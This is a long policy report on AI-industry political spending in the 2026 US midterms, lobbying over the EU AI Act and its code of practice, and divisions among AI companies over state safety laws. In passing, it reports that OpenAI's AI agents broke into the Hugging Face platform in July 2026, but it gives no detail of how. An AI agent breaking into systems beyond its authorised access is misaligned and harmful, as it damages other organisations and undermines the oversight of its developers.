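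### What happened in November

Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and most of the Republicans whom the AI networks had backed in close races lost. The table lists five of the candidates, with spending over the whole cycle (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The Montana percentages are from an incomplete count on the morning after the vote.

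| Race | Candidate | Backer and amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham, Republican | Leading the Future, $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana's 1st District | Aaron Flint, Republican | Leading the Future, $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Florida's 25th District | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Leading the Future, $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida's 25th District | Scott Singer, Republican | Public First, $857,000 | Lost to Moskowitz |
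| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts, Republican | Public First, $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

About 95% of Leading the Future's money in these races went to losing candidates, as did three-quarters of Public First's. In Florida, a rare general election in which the two networks backed opposing candidates, Public First spent more than three times as much as Leading the Future, but its candidate lost. Party explains these results better than AI money does, since Democrats won every race in the table that they contested against a Republican. Ricketts's main opponent was an independent.

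Graham's defeat was the industry's most expensive loss of the autumn. She had taken over the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July, and said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers". Her opponent, Annie Andrews, set up a website named after the nickname "Data Center Darline". A Democratic group ran an advertisement claiming that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign", so the money spent to help Graham also gave her opponents something to attack.

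It is less clear that the money cost Graham the seat. Andrews also campaigned on living costs, health care and the war with Iran, in a good year for Democrats. The spending may have been a response to Graham's weakness. Rouhandeh describes an industry trying late to save its remaining allies, and a fund that backs candidates in trouble will often lose even if its advertising works.

Anger over data centres was real and widespread. Rouhandeh cites a Gallup finding that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their own area, and on election night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Jimmy Gomez, the Los Angeles Democrat the Guardrails Alliance had targeted, lost to his more left-wing challenger.

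In These Times' *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article by two organisers from the campaign group Make the Road Action, argues that this anger decided seats across the country. They credit it with defeating two Pennsylvania Republicans and electing Will Lawrence in Michigan's 7th District, and they calculate that about half the incumbents who took money from Palantir lost. The Michigan claim is plausible, because Lawrence ran on holding AI companies to account. The Palantir figure means little without the defeat rate of similar incumbents who took none, especially in a year when Republicans were losing anyway.

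The paper also cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 56% of voters called data centres a key issue in choosing whom to support for Congress. AI ranked 29th in the Blue Rose survey, but the two results may not conflict. The polls were months apart, and a voter can care about her electricity bill without caring much about AI policy. It is also easier to call something a key issue than to rank it above 38 others.

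### Why a high win rate proves little

High win rates are weak evidence of influence for both Fairshake and the AI networks, because they mostly backed favourites. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win. White's *Election results*, a snapshot from election night, looks back at the primaries for 88 seats where crypto and AI super PACs had spent money. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but 28% of the money went to the losing side because they spent most heavily where the outcome was in doubt.

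An invented fund that backs 50 candidates shows how far picking favourites can take a win rate.

| Type of race | Candidates backed | Chance of winning with no help | Expected wins with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 40 | 97% | 38.8 |
| Likely | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |
| Toss-up | 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| All | 50 | | 45.6 |

Suppose 46 of the fund's 50 candidates win and it announces a success rate of 92%. Without its spending, the same candidates would have been expected to win 45.6 races, or 91%. Luck alone would usually put the number between 44 and 47, so the 46 wins are no evidence that the fund changed anything.

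These results don't show that the money failed, either. If the fund's advertising raised its candidates' chances in the four toss-ups from 50% to 70%, a very large effect, it would still add only 0.8 of a win on average, too little to distinguish from luck. Detecting an effect would require comparing the results of many close races with the odds before the money arrived. The AI networks entered too few close general-election races in 2026 for that comparison.

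A win rate also doesn't account for the donors' goals. Leading the Future can count Bores's defeat as a success even though Lasher wants much the same rules.

### What the networks and Sam Altman said

On the morning of the election, Curi (2026) predicted in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the rival AI groups would be quick to claim victories and explain away losses. Leading the Future had been more restrained after its best-known win, Bores's defeat in June. When Axios asked about it, the group's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the defeat. The restraint could as easily have been tact, since the winner had just rebuked the AI companies from the stage.

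Public First Action's candidate lost, but the group raised $20 million in late June. Its organisers attributed the money to a growing backlash against the industry's super PACs, according to Axios. Outsiders cannot tell whether it came from many angry people or from a few rich donors who had already planned to give.

A month before the general election, Sam Altman said more bluntly that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated this as a confession. But OpenAI's staff were already pressing Brockman to stop funding Leading the Future, so calling the spending a failure was also an easy way for Altman to side with them.

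After the November vote, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Graham's defeat and the ballot measures give that some support, and the industry gained little from its largest expenditures. But voters can oppose data centres without supporting AI safety rules. Public First had also backed several Republicans in a year when many Republicans lost, and its largest investment was in Bores.

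## Campaigns to weaken or delay the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

EU politics has no equivalent of the super PAC. The European Commission, whose members do not stand for election, drafts EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, amend and pass them. AI companies opposed the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by meeting officials and members of parliament, persuading national governments to take their side in the Council, and helping write the technical documents that followed the Act. American companies also asked the US government for help.

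### OpenAI's 2022 paper

The Commission's original 2021 proposal put the strictest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. In 2022 legislators considered treating general-purpose systems as high-risk too, and that September OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper opposing the idea. Perrigo (2023) obtained the paper through freedom of information requests and reported on it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote. Microsoft and Google likewise argued that the duties should fall on companies that use a model for risky purposes.

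OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It wanted exceptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions. It also asked to be allowed to make quick safety updates to its systems without waiting for a new official assessment, which is a sensible request even if you want strict rules.

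The text that Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. But much larger companies had asked for some of the same things, so the paper is weak evidence of OpenAI's own influence. Parliament also added new duties for "foundation models", its name at the time for powerful general-purpose models. OpenAI said it had supported a separate category for them. In May, however, Sam Altman had warned that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, though he soon withdrew the warning.

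### Meetings and budgets

The most detailed count of lobbying from this period is *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings about AI in 2023, up to 12 October, of which 185 (67%) were with companies or trade associations and about a tenth were with civil society groups. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google had ten meetings with commissioners or their staff.

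The parliamentary count includes any registered meeting whose description mentioned AI, and many of these meetings may have had nothing to do with general-purpose models. It also misses meetings that members did not register, and at the time only members with leading roles on a law had to register theirs. The numbers are good evidence that industry had more access, but they don't show what anyone asked for or got.

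The group also found that the technology industry's lobbying budgets rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. Lobbyists declare these totals themselves in the EU's Transparency Register. The totals cover lobbying on every subject, so nobody can work out from them how much was spent on AI. They also largely leave out lobbying of national governments, which nearly changed the outcome in late 2023.

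### France, Germany and Italy against binding duties

By autumn 2023, Parliament, the Council and the Commission were negotiating the final text of the AI Act in private. Meta sent governments a 134-page table in the negotiators' format, with a column for its preferred wording. Microsoft asked them to remove references to independent experts. In August, the US government had suggested that such experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

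Two European start-ups had more influence with their own governments. Mistral was founded in Paris that May, with Cédric O, a former French digital minister, as a co-founding adviser. He wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models, and he helped start an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, that opposed the rules. Germany's government championed Aleph Alpha, which had funding from SAP and Bosch, according to Fortune (2023).

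At a meeting on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting two hours early (Taylor Wessing, *AI Act at risk*, 2023). The three governments then wrote a joint paper, seen by Reuters, proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). Developers would publish technical data sheets about their models. The governments also wanted leeway on sanctions (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*). Under this plan, the law would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

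The governments probably wanted to protect their own start-ups, but OpenAI and Google had more to gain because they had far more customers for their models. Mistral also represented partly American interests, since one of its major investors was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google and a long-standing opponent of EU AI rules.

In December the negotiators agreed on binding duties anyway. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Corporate Europe Observatory later said that the negotiators had severely weakened most of the binding obligations. The negotiators dropped an earlier proposal for regular checks by independent auditors, but the three governments did not get their main demand. The companies'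 most useful gain was that the Act left the details to a code of practice that had not yet been written.

### Writing the code of practice

The code describes how a developer can meet its duties under the Act, and signing it is voluntary. Independent experts led the drafting for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Nearly 400 organisations took part.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl based on interviews and confidential lobbying papers, reports that model developers had their own workshops with the experts in charge, while other participants attended crowded online meetings. American companies made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops. In the online meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and could react to speakers only with emojis. Sources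 said the organisers never sent them minutes of the developers' workshops, despite promising to.

Google complained that other groups heavily outnumbered developers. There is a case for separate talks with developers, since only they know how they test their models, and Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain pointed out that the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society. Withholding the minutes is harder to justify.

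The consultants who supported the drafting also had ties to the industry. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Accenture owned Intellera, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of the Centre for European Policy Studies. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaigners were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Insiders said the consultants mostly ran meetings and summarised comments, so their ties probably matter less than the workshops.

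The clearest evidence of influence is that, between the second draft (December 2024) and the third (March 2025), the experts softened several commitments that companies had attacked.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" |
| Datasets bought from others | Check them for copyright problems | Make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information |
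| Uses of the model that infringe copyright | Prohibited | Make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

Google and Microsoft had used identical words to ask for the first change. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The US mission to the EU, by contrast, sent the Commission a letter against the code and also asked it to pause the Act, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025).

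The companies had leverage because a voluntary code is of little use if the largest developers refuse to sign it. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," one civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory. Meta's chief lobbyist had already said the company would not sign without significant changes.

The changes did less damage to AI safety than to copyright and civil rights. Developers still had to assess dangers such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. Companies had also fought outside testing. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected that mandatory third-party risk assessments could expose trade secrets and create bottlenecks. The final code commits developers of the most powerful models to independent outside evaluation, with exceptions, such as when they cannot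 find a qualified evaluator. By contrast, California's legislators removed outside audits from SB 53.

### The safety groups in Brussels

AI safety groups lobbied for binding rules throughout. During the 2023 negotiations, The Future Society published a report on the risks of advanced models, and AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November warning against relying on self-regulation. The Future of Life Institute criticised the Commission for disproportionately helping the largest companies, and its head of EU policy, Risto Uuk, runs a newsletter on the Act. These groups' spending is hard to compare with the industry's, because Corporate Europe Observatory counts their meetings together with those of consumer and human rights groups.

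These allies had somewhat different aims. Corporate Europe Observatory argued in 2023 that talk of existential risk suited the large companies because it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. The third draft partly supports that complaint, since it still required companies to assess catastrophic risks but made assessing discrimination optional. But the companies had also opposed binding duties on catastrophic risk, so the safety groups were hardly serving the companies' interests.

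### The campaign to "stop the clock"

The duties for general-purpose models were due to start on 2 August 2025. The code was due in May, but the Commission did not publish it until 10 July, leaving companies 23 days to study it. At that point, the Commission had not yet published its guidance on which companies the rules covered.

On 3 July more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on both the high-risk duties and those for general-purpose models. CCIA, the trade association that lobbied for preemption in Washington, had also called for a pause. The Commission refused, as IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports.

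The executives' complaint about the late guidance was fair, but it was weaker for general-purpose models than for high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models had known their basic duties since the Act became law in 2024, the Commission could not fine them until August 2026, and models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. Companies making high-risk software, such as hiring tools, were waiting for technical standards that did not yet exist.

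Their other argument was competitiveness. The 150 companies had warned in 2023 of a "critical productivity gap" with America, and the unsigned German paper said that overly complex rules would make it harder for the EU to compete globally. But the heaviest duties apply to only a handful of developers. Removing those duties would leave more of the work of managing risks to European firms that build products on someone else's model and know less about its dangers. Even Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said earlier that year that Europe's key problem was its fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*.

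Mistral signed the code despite having asked for the pause. *Early application of the AI Act*, from the European Audiovisual Observatory, lists it among more than 25 signatories, along with Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed. Meta refused on 18 July. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the chapters on transparency and copyright.

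Refusing to sign the code has a limited effect. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that companies that do not sign are still bound by the Act and can show compliance in another way. By refusing, Meta avoided the code's detailed commitments but gave up the legal certainty that signing provides. xAI's choice does not fit well with a campaign against safety rules, since it accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks.

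### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compared the proposals with large technology companies' lobbying positions. The matches between them suggest industry influence, but the Commission also had its own reasons to propose changes, because the standards for high-risk systems were late.

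The AI part became law in July 2026 and took effect on the 27th. News reports that the EU had "delayed the AI Act" were only partly right.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The same duties for models already on the market by then | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to investigate and fine their developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
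| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 113 of the Act sets these dates. Provisions without their own date apply from 2 August 2026. The duties for general-purpose models, in Chapter V, apply from 2 August 2025 (*Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, amended text at ai-act-law.eu). The Commission's powers to investigate developers, in Articles 88 to 94, have no separate date, and Article 113 expressly excludes the fines in Article 101 from the early start, so both began on 2 August 2026. The year without enforcement was part of the original law and did not result from the 2025 campaign.

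The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) changes the dates for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models. Two smaller changes affect developers. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through binding legislation, on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect". The AI Office also becomes the only supervisor for most products that a company builds on its own model, which strengthens central enforcement.

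### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce risks and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

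The EU gained new powers to enforce the AI Act days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, complained that Europe had responded to the break-in with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The complaint is evidence against the large companies' claim that small businesses mainly want fewer rules.

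The Commission soon took a harder line. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also called the Act "fully enforced", which was true of the general-purpose rules but not of the postponed rules for high-risk systems.

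The AI Office may struggle to carry out such threats. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain has called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus requires the office to have "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process, where companies and governments can lobby again.

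## Divisions within the technology industry

The companies that split over the EU's code of practice in 2025 had looked more united a year earlier in California. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* reported that more than 150 organisations and individuals opposed SB 1047, outnumbering its supporters by more than three to one. But Meta and OpenAI welcomed SB 53 after Newsom signed it, while Andreessen Horowitz and several trade groups still objected.

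### What each company has said

The table includes only positions that a company or its leader has stated. A dash means the company has no known statement of its own, which does not make it neutral.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | 2025 moratorium | Federal standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Endorsed it before the final vote | Supported the final version | Opposed it | Prefers federal rules but would not wait for them |
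| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked for other ways to comply; in 2026 asked for stricter rules | Welcomed the final version | Endorsed preemption | Voluntary in 2025; mandatory audits and incident reports in 2026 |
| Google | Opposed it | – | – | – | Wants a "unified national framework" |
| Meta | Opposed it | "A positive step", after signature | – | – | Objects to a patchwork of state rules |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | – | – |
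| xAI | Elon Musk: "probably pass" it | – | – | – | – |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it | Praised parts; warned of harm to start-ups | – | – | Wants a law overriding state limits on model development |
| Start-up groups | Y Combinator opposed it | – | Engine opposed the legislature's version | – | – |

Anthropic and OpenAI both sent letters about SB 1047 on 21 August 2024. They agreed that in principle the federal government should handle the risks the bill addressed, but disagreed about whether California should wait for it to do so. Anthropic expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. OpenAI pointed to President Biden's executive order and several bills in Congress as signs that federal work was under way. Congress did not act in time. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it again doubted that federal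 action would come soon enough, though it too disliked "a patchwork of state regulations".

OpenAI has changed its position the most. In August 2025, Lehane (2025), writing for the company, asked California to accept the EU's code or a federal safety agreement in place of its own rules. The EU's code imposes duties much like California's, but a federal testing agreement does not have to require a company to publish anything, so the second option could have left the law with little effect. By July 2026, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) called for a federal law with independent audits, incident reports, security standards and whistleblower protections. He also praised California, New York and Illinois for passing similar laws, which he hoped would add up to a national standard.

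Microsoft sent legislators a long letter about SB 1047, which The Markup grouped with the opponents' letters but did not quote. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, had concentrated their New York spending on bills like the RAISE Act, though spending alone does not show what they asked for. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, the head of the trade association INCOMPAS lobbied for the moratorium on behalf of members that include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google.

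A trade association's position is only a rough guide to what each member wants. Anthropic belonged to TechNet, which had proposed a moratorium, but Anthropic's chief executive opposed the one in Congress. A company can also speak mildly about a bill that its association opposes. Tech Policy Press noted that Meta and OpenAI spoke favorably of SB 53 after it became law, although CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, whose members include some of the big developers, had urged Newsom to veto it.

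Developers and investors also behaved differently while New York's RAISE Act was being written. Alex Bores said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that he had sent drafts to the leading AI companies and that some had engaged in detail. He said venture capital groups in California had declined to propose edits and then spent money to kill the bill. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed New York lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 that year. Bores was describing his opponents, but Scott Wiener had made much the same complaint about venture investors in 2024.

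### What might explain the split

The industry's positions shifted between 2024 and 2025 partly because the laws had become weaker. Tech:NYC (2025) warned in June that bills such as the RAISE Act would "squander" New York's lead in AI. In December, after Hochul had rewritten the act, Tech:NYC called the result "a positive step". It is harder to explain why companies reacted differently to the same text.

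Meta's practice of giving models away explains its position fairly well, since SB 53 dropped the rules in SB 1047 that most threatened open models. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) had much less money at stake and shared SB 1047's goals, but they also wanted changes to protect open-source developers, so the worry about open models was not just a cover for Meta's commercial interests. However, Google and OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, even though they kept their leading models closed.

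Compliance costs do not explain the companies' positions well. The largest firms can best afford lawyers and auditors, yet Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic, a much smaller company, called the bill's burden "feasible". xAI was a year old and had more to gain from light rules than an established developer, but Musk supported the bill.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. The law had not required the company to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face the month before. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

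In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, says such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newcomers. For that to happen, California would have to extend the rules to smaller firms, which SB 53 mostly exempts. In 2025 OpenAI asked the state to exempt small developers.

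The argument is stronger when applied to rivals of similar size. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If it was going to accept these burdens anyway, a law that also imposed them on Google and xAI would remove a disadvantage. Anthropic had made a similar case for SB 53, arguing that without it, competition might push developers to cut back their safety programmes. Lobbying for such a law would look the same whether a company's reasons were selfish or good.

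Investors have different interests from developers because they own pieces of many companies. a16z told Wiener in 2024 that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. This helps explain why the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, warned that SB 53 "risks squeezing out startups" (Fortune, 2025), even though the law exempts them from its main duties. Venture funds make most of their money from the few startups that become very large, and those startups would eventually lose the exemption. But a16z has also invested in OpenAI, which later asked for stricter rules, and Transformer lists investors among the RAISE Act's supporters.

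Beliefs about risk are hard to separate from interests when the two align. Fortune (2024) noted that Yann LeCun, then Meta's leading AI scientist, opposed SB 1047 while Geoffrey Hinton supported it. LeCun's view suited his employer, though it may still have been sincere. Researchers who backed the bill against their employers' position are more informative cases, because their views could have harmed their own interests.

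On 26 August 2024, Elon Musk wrote that California "should probably pass" SB 1047, citing the "risk to the public" and his more than 20 years of advocating AI regulation. He was suing OpenAI at the time and may have welcomed a law that constrained it, but the bill would have applied to his own company, xAI, on the same terms. Sincere concern explains his statement better than commercial interest does, though it fits less well with xAI's later decision to comply with SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety framework.

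A company that believes AI is dangerous may still oppose a particular law to regulate it. OpenAI said in 2024 that it shared SB 1047's aim of developing frontier models safely, but it opposed the bill because it was state legislation.

The timing of OpenAI's request in August 2026 fits a wish to look responsible. In a cynical reading by *Business Insider*'s Pranav Dixit, relayed by The Next Web, OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then takes credit for slowing them down. The legislative session was also nearly over, so asking for an amendment committed the company to little. But reputation doesn't explain well why Meta refused to sign the EU's code when most of its competitors signed it.

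None of these explanations accounts for every row of the table. Open models and investment portfolios explain the positions of Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, which have been the steadiest. Events, above all the Hugging Face break-in, better explain OpenAI's reversal, as does the fact that the company had begun paying for safeguards its rivals might skip.

### OpenAI's policy and its president's money

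OpenAI is not among the large donors in Leading the Future's filings. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave their $25 million as individuals. The filings do not cover gifts to the network's nonprofit, so they would not show one from OpenAI.

At first the company and the super PAC differed little on policy. Leading the Future attacked the original RAISE Act as an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws", as Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It supported the final version, which Lehane called "a big step in the right direction".

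The gap between OpenAI's policy positions and those of Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helped fund, widened in 2026. By July OpenAI was asking for mandatory audits and incident reports, but Leading the Future's published test for candidates mentioned neither. The group could therefore have supported a candidate who opposed everything OpenAI was asking for.

Outsiders mostly ignored the distinction between a company's money and the personal money of the person who runs it. Rogelberg described the Bores race as a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI. A legislator who fears an attack has little reason to care which kind of money pays for it. Anthropic also separates its company gifts, which it restricts to public education, from Dario Amodei's personal donation, but both support the policies the company asks for.

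### Whether Anthropic provoked Leading the Future

Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress blames Anthropic for the contest. He told Rogelberg that if Anthropic had not tried to advance state AI laws, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." He is not neutral, since his group's members include Andreessen Horowitz, a founder of Leading the Future.

The dates count against the strong version of his claim. Andreessen and Horowitz made their first gifts on 22 August 2025, and the network announced itself three days later. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September and made its first gift to Public First Action the following February. Andreessen Horowitz had been opposing state bills since June 2024, before Anthropic offered even conditional support for SB 1047.

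The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium, eight weeks before Leading the Future launched, is a more likely trigger. The same investors had also just seen from Fairshake what a super PAC might do for them. Amodei had publicly opposed the moratorium, so the founders may well have seen Anthropic as an obstacle. But nonprofits sponsored SB 1047, Bores and Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act, and the senators who turned against the moratorium had their own reasons. Leading the Future would have had laws to fight even without Anthropic, but it probably would not have faced a rival with $40 million from the company.

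### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. One of them, who worked at Google DeepMind, later said in remarks relayed by The Next Web that government action was still needed after OpenAI's voluntary pause in August because only the leading companies were in a position to slow down. The employee asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

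In September Amodei called for a slowdown. Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed him. Supporting a general aim required little of them, and Amodei did not set out detailed legislation until November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

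David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), repeating a charge he had made against Anthropic the year before. The charge fits the power to block training better than it fits the waiting period. The waiting period would hurt the leading developer most, because its rivals could use the time to catch up. The power to block training could protect the leaders if officials used it to stop a newcomer from building a model as strong as those already on sale.

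On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity was easy to game.

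OpenAI's lobbying did change in 2026, but the change began before these statements by executives. In August, Lehane asked for a stricter SB 53 and told *The Guardian* that he wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development. On 9 September, according to Nair (2026), OpenAI endorsed four California bills then awaiting Newsom's decision. One required independent assessments of AI risks and another set standards for AI auditors. A letter from OpenAI (2026) confirms its support for a third, on children's use of chatbots. These endorsements are better evidence of a change than the August request, because Newsom could have signed the bills into law.

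Political spending changed less. Leading the Future kept spending until the election, and Brockman decided not to give again after pressure from his staff. None of the three executives who backed Amodei's September call is a large donor to the network, whose super PACs got most of their money from Andreessen and Horowitz.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote in *The Guardian* in August that companies "can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails". The positions of their trade associations are a good indication of whether companies have stopped fighting such guardrails. CCIA, which lobbies for Google and Meta, was not among the FRONTIER Act's quoted supporters in July.

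## Whether the money decided what became law

Political money decided a bill's fate only if the bill would have fared differently without it. Nobody can observe how California's 2024 session would have gone without the lobbyists, so any answer has to rely on comparisons, which can mislead in several ways.

Companies spend most where the outcome is close and have little reason to lobby against a bill that will die anyway, so heavy spending can accompany frequent defeats even when the money helps. Donors also give to politicians who already agree with them, which has the opposite effect of making the money seem to buy votes the donors would have had anyway. When both sides spend, their efforts may cancel out. Records of bills passed and defeated also omit any bill that a legislator was too nervous to introduce.

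AI companies' opposition to SB 1047 could also have mattered without any spending, since Governor Newsom would still have known that a major California industry disliked the bill. Some of their objections were also correct. Legislators rewrote the bill's shutdown rule after critics found a gap in it, and a good argument might have led to that change without lobbying.

### What political scientists have measured

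Much of the research on money in Congress looks at votes. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) surveyed nearly 40 articles on whether contributions from political action committees (PACs) change how members vote. In about three out of four tests, the contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position.

They also ran their own test on the House from 1978 to 1994, using the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's 0-to-100 score of how often members vote its way. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points, while a change in the party holding the seat moved the score by more than 30. When they compared each member only with the same member in other years, which removes the influence of lasting beliefs, the effect of the money disappeared.

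Ansolabehere and colleagues point out that if the sugar industry could really turn about $200,000 in gifts into $1 billion in benefits, it and everyone else should give far more. The same reasoning applies to AI. Anthropic alone was worth $900 billion in May 2026, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, and Leading the Future raised far less than 0.1% of that. Donors who were sure that money bought favourable laws would probably have spent more, unless they thought a small fund was enough to frighten legislators.

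For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2008), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues drew a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington between 1999 and 2002. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years. The side with more resources won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource they measured. According to a summary of the book, resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

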